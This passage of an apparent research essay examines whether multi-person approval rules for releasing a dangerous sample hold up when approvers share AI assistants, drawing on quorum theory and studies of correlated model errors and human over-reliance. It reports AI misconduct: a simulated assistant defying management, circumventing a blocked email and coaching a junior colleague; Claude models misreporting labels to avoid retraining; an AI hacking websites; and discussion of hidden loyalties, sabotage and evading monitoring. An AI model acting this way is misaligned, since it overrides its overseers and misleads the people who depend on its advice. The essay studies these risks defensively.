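One of Lynch and colleagues' simulations shows a model acting through people in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant called Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and told management, who told it to drop the matter. After the system blocked Atlas's attempt to email outside auditors, Atlas sorted the staff in its private reasoning by how likely they were to help. One colleague had said he couldn't act and another had resigned, but Atlas described a junior researcher named Jenny as "scared but possibly willing to act".

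Atlas sent Jenny the evidence and told her which outside channels a human could use. It kept her informed as the misleading result spread, and when she asked for help, it drafted a harmless-sounding question for her to post. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. In the story, Atlas's concern was legitimate, and Jenny often started the conversations.

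The case shows a model choosing the most receptive person and adapting its help to her worries without being told to. It isn't evidence that Atlas could have persuaded a real employee, because another AI model played Jenny. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to count such coaching, and they don't estimate how often it happens.

A doubtful officer may also get a second opinion from the same assistant, either by asking it to check the case for approval in a new conversation or by asking a colleague whose view came from it. Either answer would feel like confirmation. Unlike a faulty pump, the assistant could therefore reassure the person inspecting it.

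### Listing who can fail together

The number of approvers is a poor measure of safety against an attacker who can mislead several at once. Computer scientists met a similar problem when they stored copies of the same data on several servers. They commonly assumed that no more than a fixed number of servers would fail. Malkhi and Reiter (1997), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, considered servers that may behave in any way, including maliciously. They noted that break-ins may not be independent, because the same attacker may compromise all the servers that are in the same place, have the same administrators or run identical software.

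Malkhi and Reiter let designers list the sets of servers that could fail together, instead of only counting how many could fail. They call this list a fail-prone system. In any failure, all the faulty servers should belong to at least one set on the list. Smaller sets inside a listed set don't need their own entries. The usual assumption that any two servers might fail is a special case in which the list contains every pair.

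Now suppose the laboratory names five approvers. The scientific director, biosafety officer and security officer share the assistant, while the transport officer and legal officer use no AI. If no other cause links them and only one cause strikes at a time, the fail-prone sets are

{director, biosafety, security}, {transport}, {legal}

The 3-of-5 rule is unsafe because the first set contains enough approvers to release a vial. Malkhi and Reiter give a similar example of a network of local clusters, at most one of which is faulty at a time. They count clusters instead of servers. Counting the same way gives the laboratory three approvers instead of five.

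*Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) still uses the approach and sets out two requirements for one type of system. Applied to approvers, they imply that no fail-prone set should be able to approve a request alone, and that when any one set fails, the remaining approvers should still be able to approve a sound request. The five officers can't meet both requirements under any rule that needs three consents, because only two of them work without the assistant. The laboratory might reasonably give up the second requirement, since a delayed shipment is less serious than a wrongful one.

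The next table shows how often an attack through the assistant would succeed under several rules. The three officers who use the assistant have a follow rate of 0.8, and each of the other two independently wrongly approves 10% of the time.

| Rule | Can the three who share the assistant approve alone? | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | Yes | 59% |
| Any three, including transport or legal | No | 17% |
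| Any four of five | No | 10% |
| Any three, including both transport and legal | No | 1% |

The second and fourth rules still require only three consents. They are safer than the first because they specify whose consents count.

A laboratory can draw up a fail-prone list even when nobody can estimate how often attacks happen, but it has to know who depends on what. If the legal officer starts reading the assistant's briefings, she joins the first set, and any four officers then include at least three who rely on the assistant. Sets can also overlap, for instance if the director and the transport officer both answer to a manager who wants the shipment to go ahead. The list doesn't show how likely each set is to fail, so the laboratory still has to decide which possibilities are too remote to include.

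### The risk of exposure

An AI system that tried to sway several approvers would run a considerable risk of exposure, because each conversation may leave a record and the approvers may compare notes. The system would also have to recognise that several users were judging the same request, and keep its arguments consistent across sessions that may not share memory.

Anthropic made a related argument in its February report, which considered whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage government decisions. The company expected that sabotage would require the model to choose strategically what to show decision-makers and their advisers over many interactions, without being obvious about it. Anthropic had found no consistent goals that would lead the model to do this, and considered that largely sufficient to rule out the risk. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection because it sees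 much less of its customers' use than of its own, but it thought operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations.

The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of conversations. If each suspicious conversation has a 5% chance of alerting someone, three conversations have a 14% chance and sixty have a 95% chance. A campaign to lower three officers' standards over several months would be much riskier for the attacker than giving each of them one piece of bad advice. Simple questions can also help. In the run where Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the file with zeros, it disclosed the replacement when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary had left anything out.

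However, a shipment needs only three consents on one occasion, not a long campaign. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument similarly point out that severe harm doesn't always require sustained concealment. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. This example involves software rather than persuasion, but nobody was hiding anything and ordinary controls still failed to stop a single bad change in time.

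Records also expose an attack only if someone reads them. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records. A laboratory with fewer specialists could easily miss one misleading answer in a private chat. Even if the officers compared the answers they received, they might treat three different arguments for approval as three separate pieces of evidence.

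Copies of a model can also push the same way in separate conversations without coordinating, because they share a disposition. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that developers would use this label to train future models out of such refusals. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of separate calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3%. Models from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of calls, though Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Stricter instructions reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%.

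The exposure objection is strongest when an AI system would have to run a long campaign by itself. It is weaker when the system has a hidden loyalty, because the trainer has already done the coordinating. It is weaker still when an instruction is hidden in the application, because the officers themselves would deliver it to every session. A human attacker may not mind if the laboratory eventually finds out and stops using the assistant, because by then the vial will have left the building.

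## Whether different AI models fail separately

A laboratory worried about relying on one assistant could give its officers different ones. If the security officer used one company's product and the biosafety officer used another's, a mistake in one model might reach only one of them. This works to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Several research groups have measured this and found that models from different companies err together much more often than they would by chance, though less often than copies of a single model.

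### How many people share one model

The US military shows how one company's models can spread quickly through a large workforce. According to Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), the Pentagon announced the GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and officials expected other companies' models to follow soon, but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August 2026. By June the platform had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

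So for almost nine months, any two colleagues who used the platform were both using Gemini. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified material, and none of these reports describes anyone using it to approve a dangerous action. But people use it for documents on planning, policy and logistics, and an approver may read such documents without knowing that an AI helped write them, as the laboratory's scientific director did.

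A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid dependence on one vendor. But offering three products doesn't ensure that three approvers will use different ones. If each approver picks one of the three at random, they will all use different products only 22% of the time. If 80% of staff stay with the product that came first and 10% use each of the other two, the figure falls to 5%, and all three approvers will use the same product about half the time.

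### How often different companies' models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

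Whether assistants fail separately matters to officers who compare the answers they get. If one assistant confuses the receiving institute with a reputable one and the other makes an unrelated mistake, the answers will probably conflict and someone may investigate. If both confuse the same two institutes, comparing the answers will only reassure the officers.

On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy made more difference. By the same analysis, two models from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

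Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. In the data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Two closely related Meta models agreed slightly less, at 97%. A laboratory that had bought the Google and Writer models to get two separate opinions would have gained little from the second model.

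*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the paper's similarity measure counts only agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show.

They also tested how well one model can check another. Nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. An officer who asks a second company's assistant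 to check the first one's advice may therefore get approval for mistakes that both assistants make.

The correlation between two models' errors is the more useful figure for a k-of-n rule. In Kohli's study of models from seven companies, this correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs, so some combinations of products would protect a laboratory much better than others.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average of 0.40 between four small open models from different developers. The test used questions about common misconceptions, which may have raised the figure.

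*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In the first of its three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two people with no shared information or biases made separate random guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the probability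 of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

### Separate conversations with one model

If all the officers have the same product, they could at least consult it separately. This gives some protection, because a model's answers vary somewhat from one conversation to the next. When Begin and colleagues ran the same model several times on the same questions, the average correlation between the runs' errors was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

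Part of this depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%, because randomness makes the errors more independent partly by adding new ones.

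Separate conversations can also agree because they contain the same irrelevant detail. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four separate calls to one model. Each call decided whether to take part in an activity without communicating with the others, and the group did best if about a third of its members took part. Most prompts also included an identification code irrelevant to the task.

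When each call received its own random code, the groups did about as well as they would have by choosing at random. When all four calls received the same code, 91% of the groups using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. The models tended to take part if the code, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its possible range, although nobody had told them to do so. Identical prompts without a code did not produce this level of agreement. GPT-6 Sol's groups were then unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance.

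Telling the models to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, since 61% and 69% of the groups were still unanimous.

Judging a shipment is not an arbitrary choice, and an assistant may have good reasons to give every officer the same answer. But the officers all paste in the same file, and in a close case a detail such as its reference number could tip every conversation the same way. The code in the main experiment seemed to identify the model itself, rather than a record as a shipment number does. When Ezaki and colleagues relabelled the code as a record number, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 59% of the time, less than before but still about three times the rate expected by chance.

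Using a second vendor's model might not solve this problem. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of the codes, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed the models.

### What a second vendor is worth

The measured correlations can go into the laboratory's earlier calculation, in which an assistant favours 2% of harmful requests. If e is that probability and c is the correlation between two assistants' errors, both assistants favour the same harmful request with probability

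e² + c × e × (1 − e)

If the errors of two vendors' assistants have a correlation of 0.4, both assistants favour 0.82% of harmful requests. When one favours a harmful request, the other also favours it 41% of the time, compared with 2% if their errors were independent.

The table applies this to two officers who must both consent. As before, the follow rate is 0.8, and an officer approves 1% of the harmful requests that the assistant doesn't favour.

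| Where the two officers get advice | Correlation between the advice errors | Harmful requests approved per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer from one assistant | 1 | 1,290 |
| Separate conversations with one model | 0.68 | 900 |
| Models from different vendors | 0.40 | 560 |
| Models that err independently | 0 | 67 |

Using a second vendor is worthwhile because it cuts the risk by more than half compared with having approvers share one answer. But the risk is still about eight times what it would be if the two vendors' models erred independently.

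The laboratory has three officers, so with two vendors at least two officers would use the same product. If those two receive the same answer and the third officer uses the other vendor, the 3-of-3 rule lets through about 430 harmful requests in 100,000, compared with 1,024 when all three share one answer. Under a 2-of-3 rule the second vendor would help less, because the two officers with the same product could approve a request by themselves.

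These correlations come from tests in which the models were often wrong. Nobody has measured the correlation for the rare, serious errors that concern the laboratory, and it could be higher or lower.

### Why separately built models share mistakes

Spiro suggests three possible reasons but doesn't test them: companies train their models on much of the same public internet, refine them in similar ways, and use the same general architecture.

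If a widely copied web page gives the wrong licence status for an institute, models from several companies may learn the same error. Buying from more vendors doesn't remove that shared source of error.

Refinement usually includes preference training, in which developers use pairs of answers to train a model to favour the ones that people or other models preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this step. The correlation between the errors of separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. They attribute the rise to preference training, which they say concentrates a model's answers on the kind it rewards, even when those answers are wrong.

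This experiment compared each version of the model with itself, so it helps explain why separate conversations with one assistant produce the same errors. It doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike, though that could happen if the companies' preferences are similar enough.

Another possibility is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A model trained this way can learn the first model's false beliefs along with its skills, even if different companies made the two models. An undisclosed link, through distillation or something else, could explain why the Google and Writer models were so alike, though Kim and colleagues did not establish one.

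Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody would notice in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to train a "student" that started from the same base model. The student became fond of owls too, although the sequences contained no references to them. When the researchers trained a teacher to behave badly, its number sequences made the student behave badly too.

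The effect generally did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This is not guaranteed when the models start from different parameters.

For approvers, the base model therefore matters more than the brand. Suppose two vendors adapt the same open model, and one trains its product on the other's outputs. That product could pick up a hidden bias towards an institute even if its vendor had removed every mention of the institute from the training data. Products with different base models seem much less likely to pick up a hidden bias this way, but they can still copy each other's visible mistakes.

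### How far the measurements apply to approvers

Hard questions raise all of these correlations, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs predicts. Two officers who receive bad advice are equally misled whether the models share a lineage or the file is difficult, but the cause affects what the laboratory should do. If models err together only on requests that everyone finds hard, an officer working without AI would often fail on the same ones.

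Kohli tested this with items that 100 people had labelled. He grouped the items by how much the people disagreed, then simulated models that had the same error rates within each group but erred independently. A majority of the simulated models was right on about 94% of items, compared with 72% for the real models. Differences in human disagreement explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with finer groups, but up to a third on other sets of questions.

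Many of the models' shared errors were therefore not on the items that divided people most. This suggests that an officer who works without AI may be a more independent check than a second vendor's assistant. However, Kohli counted whatever most people chose as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected.

Some wrong answers are also more likely than others for nearly every model, so the 33% baseline in Kim and colleagues' study is too low. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this by using the other models in its sample to estimate how likely each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected. The average excess was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1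 is the maximum.

To find less similar pairs, Tieman and Markou also ran the models' ordinary writing through a file compressor, which can shrink two texts further together if they share patterns. Among the pairs whose writing shared the fewest patterns, the excess was 0.086, about half its level among the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the models' responses gave almost no indication of which pairs would fail together. Choosing assistants that seem to have different opinions may therefore not make their failures more independent.

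This adjustment works for comparing one pair of models with another, but it can hide part of the laboratory's risk. If every model on the market makes the same error about an institute, the method treats the error as a tempting answer rather than one shared by a particular pair, even though all the officers would still receive it.

The age of the models is another reason for caution. Spiro and Kohli both used GPT-4o, and most of the models Begin and colleagues tested were small. Current models make fewer mistakes, but shared failures have not disappeared. Tieman and Markou's sample included GPT-5.6, and Ezaki and colleagues found their effect in GPT-6 Sol.

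If AI models make more similar mistakes as they improve, a second vendor will add less protection over time. Suppose each assistant's error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the correlation between vendors' errors rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance that both assistants recommend approving a harmful request falls only from 0.82% to 0.60%. The laboratory is safer than before, but the second assistant is now right in 40% of the cases the first gets wrong, down from 59%.

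None of these studies shows that different companies' models share an aim. Two models can choose the same wrong answer in an exam without tending to push people towards the same decision. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models gave the wrong label far more often than other developers' models. This suggests that using a second vendor's model may protect the laboratory better against a model with its own aim than against ordinary mistakes.

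The same may be true of a hidden loyalty. Someone who has planted one in one company's model would have to plant another at a second company to reach every officer, unless the two models share a lineage. An instruction hidden in the shipment application reaches both models, so using a second vendor helps only if its model ignores the instruction.

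## Whether people take over the errors of the AI they consult

Correlated errors in AI models weaken a k-of-n rule only if approvers act on the models' advice. Most of the earlier calculations assumed a follow rate of 0.8. Experiments in which people received wrong advice from an AI suggest that 0.8 is realistic for some people and some questions. The measured rates range from about 20% to over 90% and depend a good deal on how sure people were beforehand and whether they found out if the AI's earlier answers were right.

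### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot asked it about slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they asked, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

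Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it gave right answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. These figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

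The figure of 79.8% reflects both persuasion and mistakes that many participants would have made without the chatbot. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one. The figure can still serve as a follow rate, because the follow rate counts every wrongful approval that accompanies bad advice, whatever the reason for it. But it fits requests that look fine at first glance. Fewer officers would probably go along with the assistant if it recommended something that looked wrong from the start.

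In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the others. Because they got both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second time limit, which made people less accurate overall but had no clear effect on how often they followed wrong advice.

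People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who did better on a two-minute reasoning test followed it less often.

### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

An approver who can't tell whether a request is sound should withhold consent, and under a 3-of-3 rule one such approver is enough to stop a shipment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure.

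Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers picked questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

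Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The AI users attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own. In one experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI averaged 30 out of 100 and people with AI averaged 76, again with no money at stake.

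Financial incentives made people only slightly more cautious. In the third experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder before every question. Among these participants, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

The effect on a panel could be larger than the effect on one person. Suppose three officers each independently withhold consent to a doubtful request at these rates. At least one of them would withhold consent 79% of the time without AI and 22% of the time with it. Real officers would often have doubts about the same requests, which would lower both figures.

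In the last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer whether or not people wanted it. This is relevant to the scientific director, who reads the assistant's briefings but never consults it. With money at stake, people declined 7% of the questions when they saw an AI answer and 39% when they didn't. Unrequested advice thus had about the same effect as advice people had asked for.

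These experiments exaggerate the harm an ordinary assistant would do, because the AI was wrong almost every time by design. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people become equally unwilling to decline when the advice is usually right. The participants were also answering film trivia with nothing to inspect, whereas an officer has a file to check.

### What a track record does

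An officer who has used an assistant for months has some idea of how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether such experience protects people from adopting an assistant's errors. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In most of the experiments, the adviser was an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants were warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

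The third experiment had 420 students. For each student's last discussion, Jones and colleagues chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded, depending on whether it had argued for the right or the wrong answer in the first four discussions and whether the students had learned the correct answer after each one.

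| | AI right in the first four discussions | AI wrong in the first four discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

If the AI had been wrong, students became much harder to mislead once they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

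Like the students who never learned the answers, the laboratory may rarely discover which of its approvals were wrong, so an unreliable assistant could keep its influence for a long time. Checking the assistant's answers and telling the officers the results would help them distrust a bad assistant, but it would also give them more reason to trust a good one. The highest figure in the table comes from students who had just seen the AI give four correct answers, and a patient attacker would benefit from this kind of trust.

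Trust in the AI was also high from the beginning. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and American adults, some participants had an AI adviser and others were advised by another participant. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first discussion, before it had a track record, the AI changed their minds 83% of the time and the human advisers 50%. The human advisers were ordinary members of the public, so the comparison doesn't show that an AI would be more convincing than an experienced colleague.

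People were poor at telling why an AI had misled them. In the first experiment, some participants learned that their AI had been wrong in all four early discussions. The AI had been following instructions to mislead them, but on a seven-point scale they rated accidental error (5.7) almost as highly as deliberate instruction (5.9) as an explanation. An officer who catches the assistant in a false statement might likewise report an ordinary mistake when someone has tampered with the assistant.

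### Persuasion and confiding

These success rates are high for research on AI persuasion. Jones and colleagues put the usual change in comparable studies at around 10 percentage points of agreement. They suggest their results may be larger because AIs argue by presenting a lot of information, which suits reasoning questions better than social and political ones. In the first two experiments, participants were also unsure of their answers to the final question.

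A change of 10 points could still matter to a panel. In the earlier social loafing example, raising each officer's error rate by that much made a joint error eight times as likely. This is only an illustration, because a change in average agreement is not the same as a change in how many people reverse a decision.

In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. The message changed 17% of their final answers, compared with 42% for a conversation. An officer who argues with the assistant about a request may therefore be more likely to adopt its errors than one who only reads its verdict, even though arguing seems more careful.

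Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. This is relevant to the biosafety officer, whose standards slipped over months of confiding in the assistant. However, the experiments were very different from his situation. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted just over a minute, and nobody confided in the AI about their working life. Participants also gave their new answers immediately afterwards, so the experiments didn't measure how long a change of mind lasts. This limitation matters a great deal for the biosafety officer, but hardly at all for the security officer, who may sign minutes after asking a question.

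### When several AIs agree

An officer might try to guard against bad advice by asking more than one AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this with 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each time, they made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

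In two of the three tasks, accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one. Five advisers gave no further improvement. Agreement among the advisers had a stronger effect than their number. The next table shows how often people kept a correct first prediction when most of a three-adviser panel was wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
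| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel led people to abandon a correct answer in 58% to 79% of cases, compared with 25% to 40% for a divided panel. People also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after divided advice.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the disagreements arose wherever the models happened to differ, not by random assignment, so those cases may have been unusual in other ways. In the income task, for example, people were already less confident about them before seeing any advice. The results for five advisers are less clear. One dissenting adviser made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in two of the tasks, but it did not significantly increase how often they kept a correct answer.

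Still, the results suggest a danger in asking several assistants that make the same mistakes. With the correlation of 0.4 used earlier for two vendors' models, a second assistant repeats the first one's bad advice 41% of the time. An officer who got the same bad advice from both might be harder to correct than an officer who had asked only one.

### From the experiments to the laboratory's risk

The measured rates can replace the assumed follow rate in the shared-adviser model. As before, the assistant recommends approving 2% of harmful requests, and an officer approves 1% of the remaining harmful requests.

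The first two rows below are based on Shaw and Nave's third experiment, and the other three are based on the third experiment by Jones and colleagues.

| Condition in the experiment | Follow rate | Approved by one officer, per 100,000 | Approved by all three, per 100,000 | Gain from three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no reward or feedback | 0.80 | 2,580 | 1,024 | 2.5 times |
| Puzzles, with reward and feedback | 0.58 | 2,134 | 384 | 5.6 times |
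| AI had been right, and people knew | 0.67 | 2,320 | 602 | 3.9 times |
| AI had been wrong, and people didn't know | 0.48 | 1,940 | 221 | 8.8 times |
| AI had been wrong, and people knew | 0.21 | 1,400 | 19 | 75 times |

From the first row to the second, a single officer's risk falls by 17% and the panel's by 62%. Even in the second row, the panel lets through 384 of every 100,000 harmful requests, while three independent officers with the same individual record would let through about one.

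Three signatures work roughly as people would hope only in the last row, where the officers know that their assistant is usually wrong, and a laboratory would not keep such an assistant.

These follow rates apply to people who received the advice. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people asked the chatbot about only 53% of the puzzles on which it was wrong. If each officer independently consulted the assistant that often and followed its bad advice 80% of the time, all three would approve about 156 harmful requests in 100,000 instead of 1,024. Letting officers choose whether to consult the assistant therefore preserves some independence, but putting its summary at the top of every file would remove most of that benefit.

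### Evidence about groups

No experiment appears to have tested a k-of-n panel whose members share an AI. Multiplying the rate at which one person follows the AI by itself therefore extrapolates from individuals to a panel, and the few studies involving groups give mixed support for this.

The closest study is *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which measured how far people who used an AI made the same errors. In two experiments at a large Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. The first experiment randomly assigned its participants to receive AI help during training, during the later diagnoses, both or neither.

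Novices who had AI help in training became more accurate, but this help led to more shared errors than help during the diagnoses did. In the second experiment, novices who had used the AI for earlier diagnoses made fewer shared errors when they later worked without it. So using the same AI doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike, possibly because an accurate AI corrects mistakes that beginners tend to share, such as overlooking the same feature of a scan.

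This is evidence against the claim that a shared AI must make a panel worse. But a panel's average performance can improve while the rare cases in which the AI misleads everyone become more dangerous, as happened in the earlier example of three officers who all began to follow a more accurate assistant. The result about training also raises a problem for the laboratory, because an officer who works without AI may be less independent than he seems if he learned the job from the assistant his colleagues use.

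Discussion may not keep people from taking over an AI's errors. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used AI to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups were more willing to give the AI credit for their correct decisions. Researchers have also found that groups over-rely on AI more than individuals do, perhaps because some members treat the AI's recommendation as a starting point and others go along with the majority. However, a panel differs from a group that reaches one decision through discussion, because each member of a panel can refuse.

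Two studies by Spiro looked for AI influence on experienced forecasters outside the laboratory. They used Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one community forecast. The first of the two covered 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the community forecast before November with the forecast from February 2023, and asked whether it had moved towards the forecasts of three AI models. Since people and models might both move towards the truth as news came in, the analysis separated the two effects:

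change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (AI forecast − earlier forecast)

Here β₂ is the share of the gap between people and AI that closed for reasons other than movement towards the truth. The estimate was 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the data are compatible with either no influence or a modest one. If the true value were 2.3%, a study of this size would have only about a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

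The timing further weakens the test. In February 2023, ChatGPT was less than three months old, and the three models that supplied the AI forecasts did not yet exist, so no forecaster could have consulted them. The community forecast is also a median, which barely moves if only a minority of people copy an AI. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether experts who use AI every day adopt its errors.

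The other study compared human and AI biases across five topics, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two were very similar (correlation 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what AI influence would produce. But only 60 questions came from the later period, so the change could easily be chance. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. If so, an assistant would often confirm mistakes that officers were already inclined to make, and they would have little reason to question it. With only five topics, this is more a hypothesis than a finding. The 0.87 correlation is also probably too high, because the human and AI errors were measured against the same outcomes.

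### Why approvers might follow less often

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, trainees and people recruited online, and they had little to check the advice against. Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to looking something up. The security officer, by contrast, can search the official register of licences, and the biosafety officer can telephone the institute. This is probably the most important difference, because an officer who checks the register doesn't have to judge whether the assistant's argument is convincing. Officers lose this advantage if they ask the assistant to do the checking.

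Approvers also know more about their subject than the students in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues. On their own, those students answered on average only about half of the questions correctly, no better than guessing. Even the students' most confident correct answers may have rested on little knowledge. An officer who has handled pathogens for 20 years should be harder to argue out of a correct judgement about packaging, though perhaps not out of one about an institute he has never heard of.

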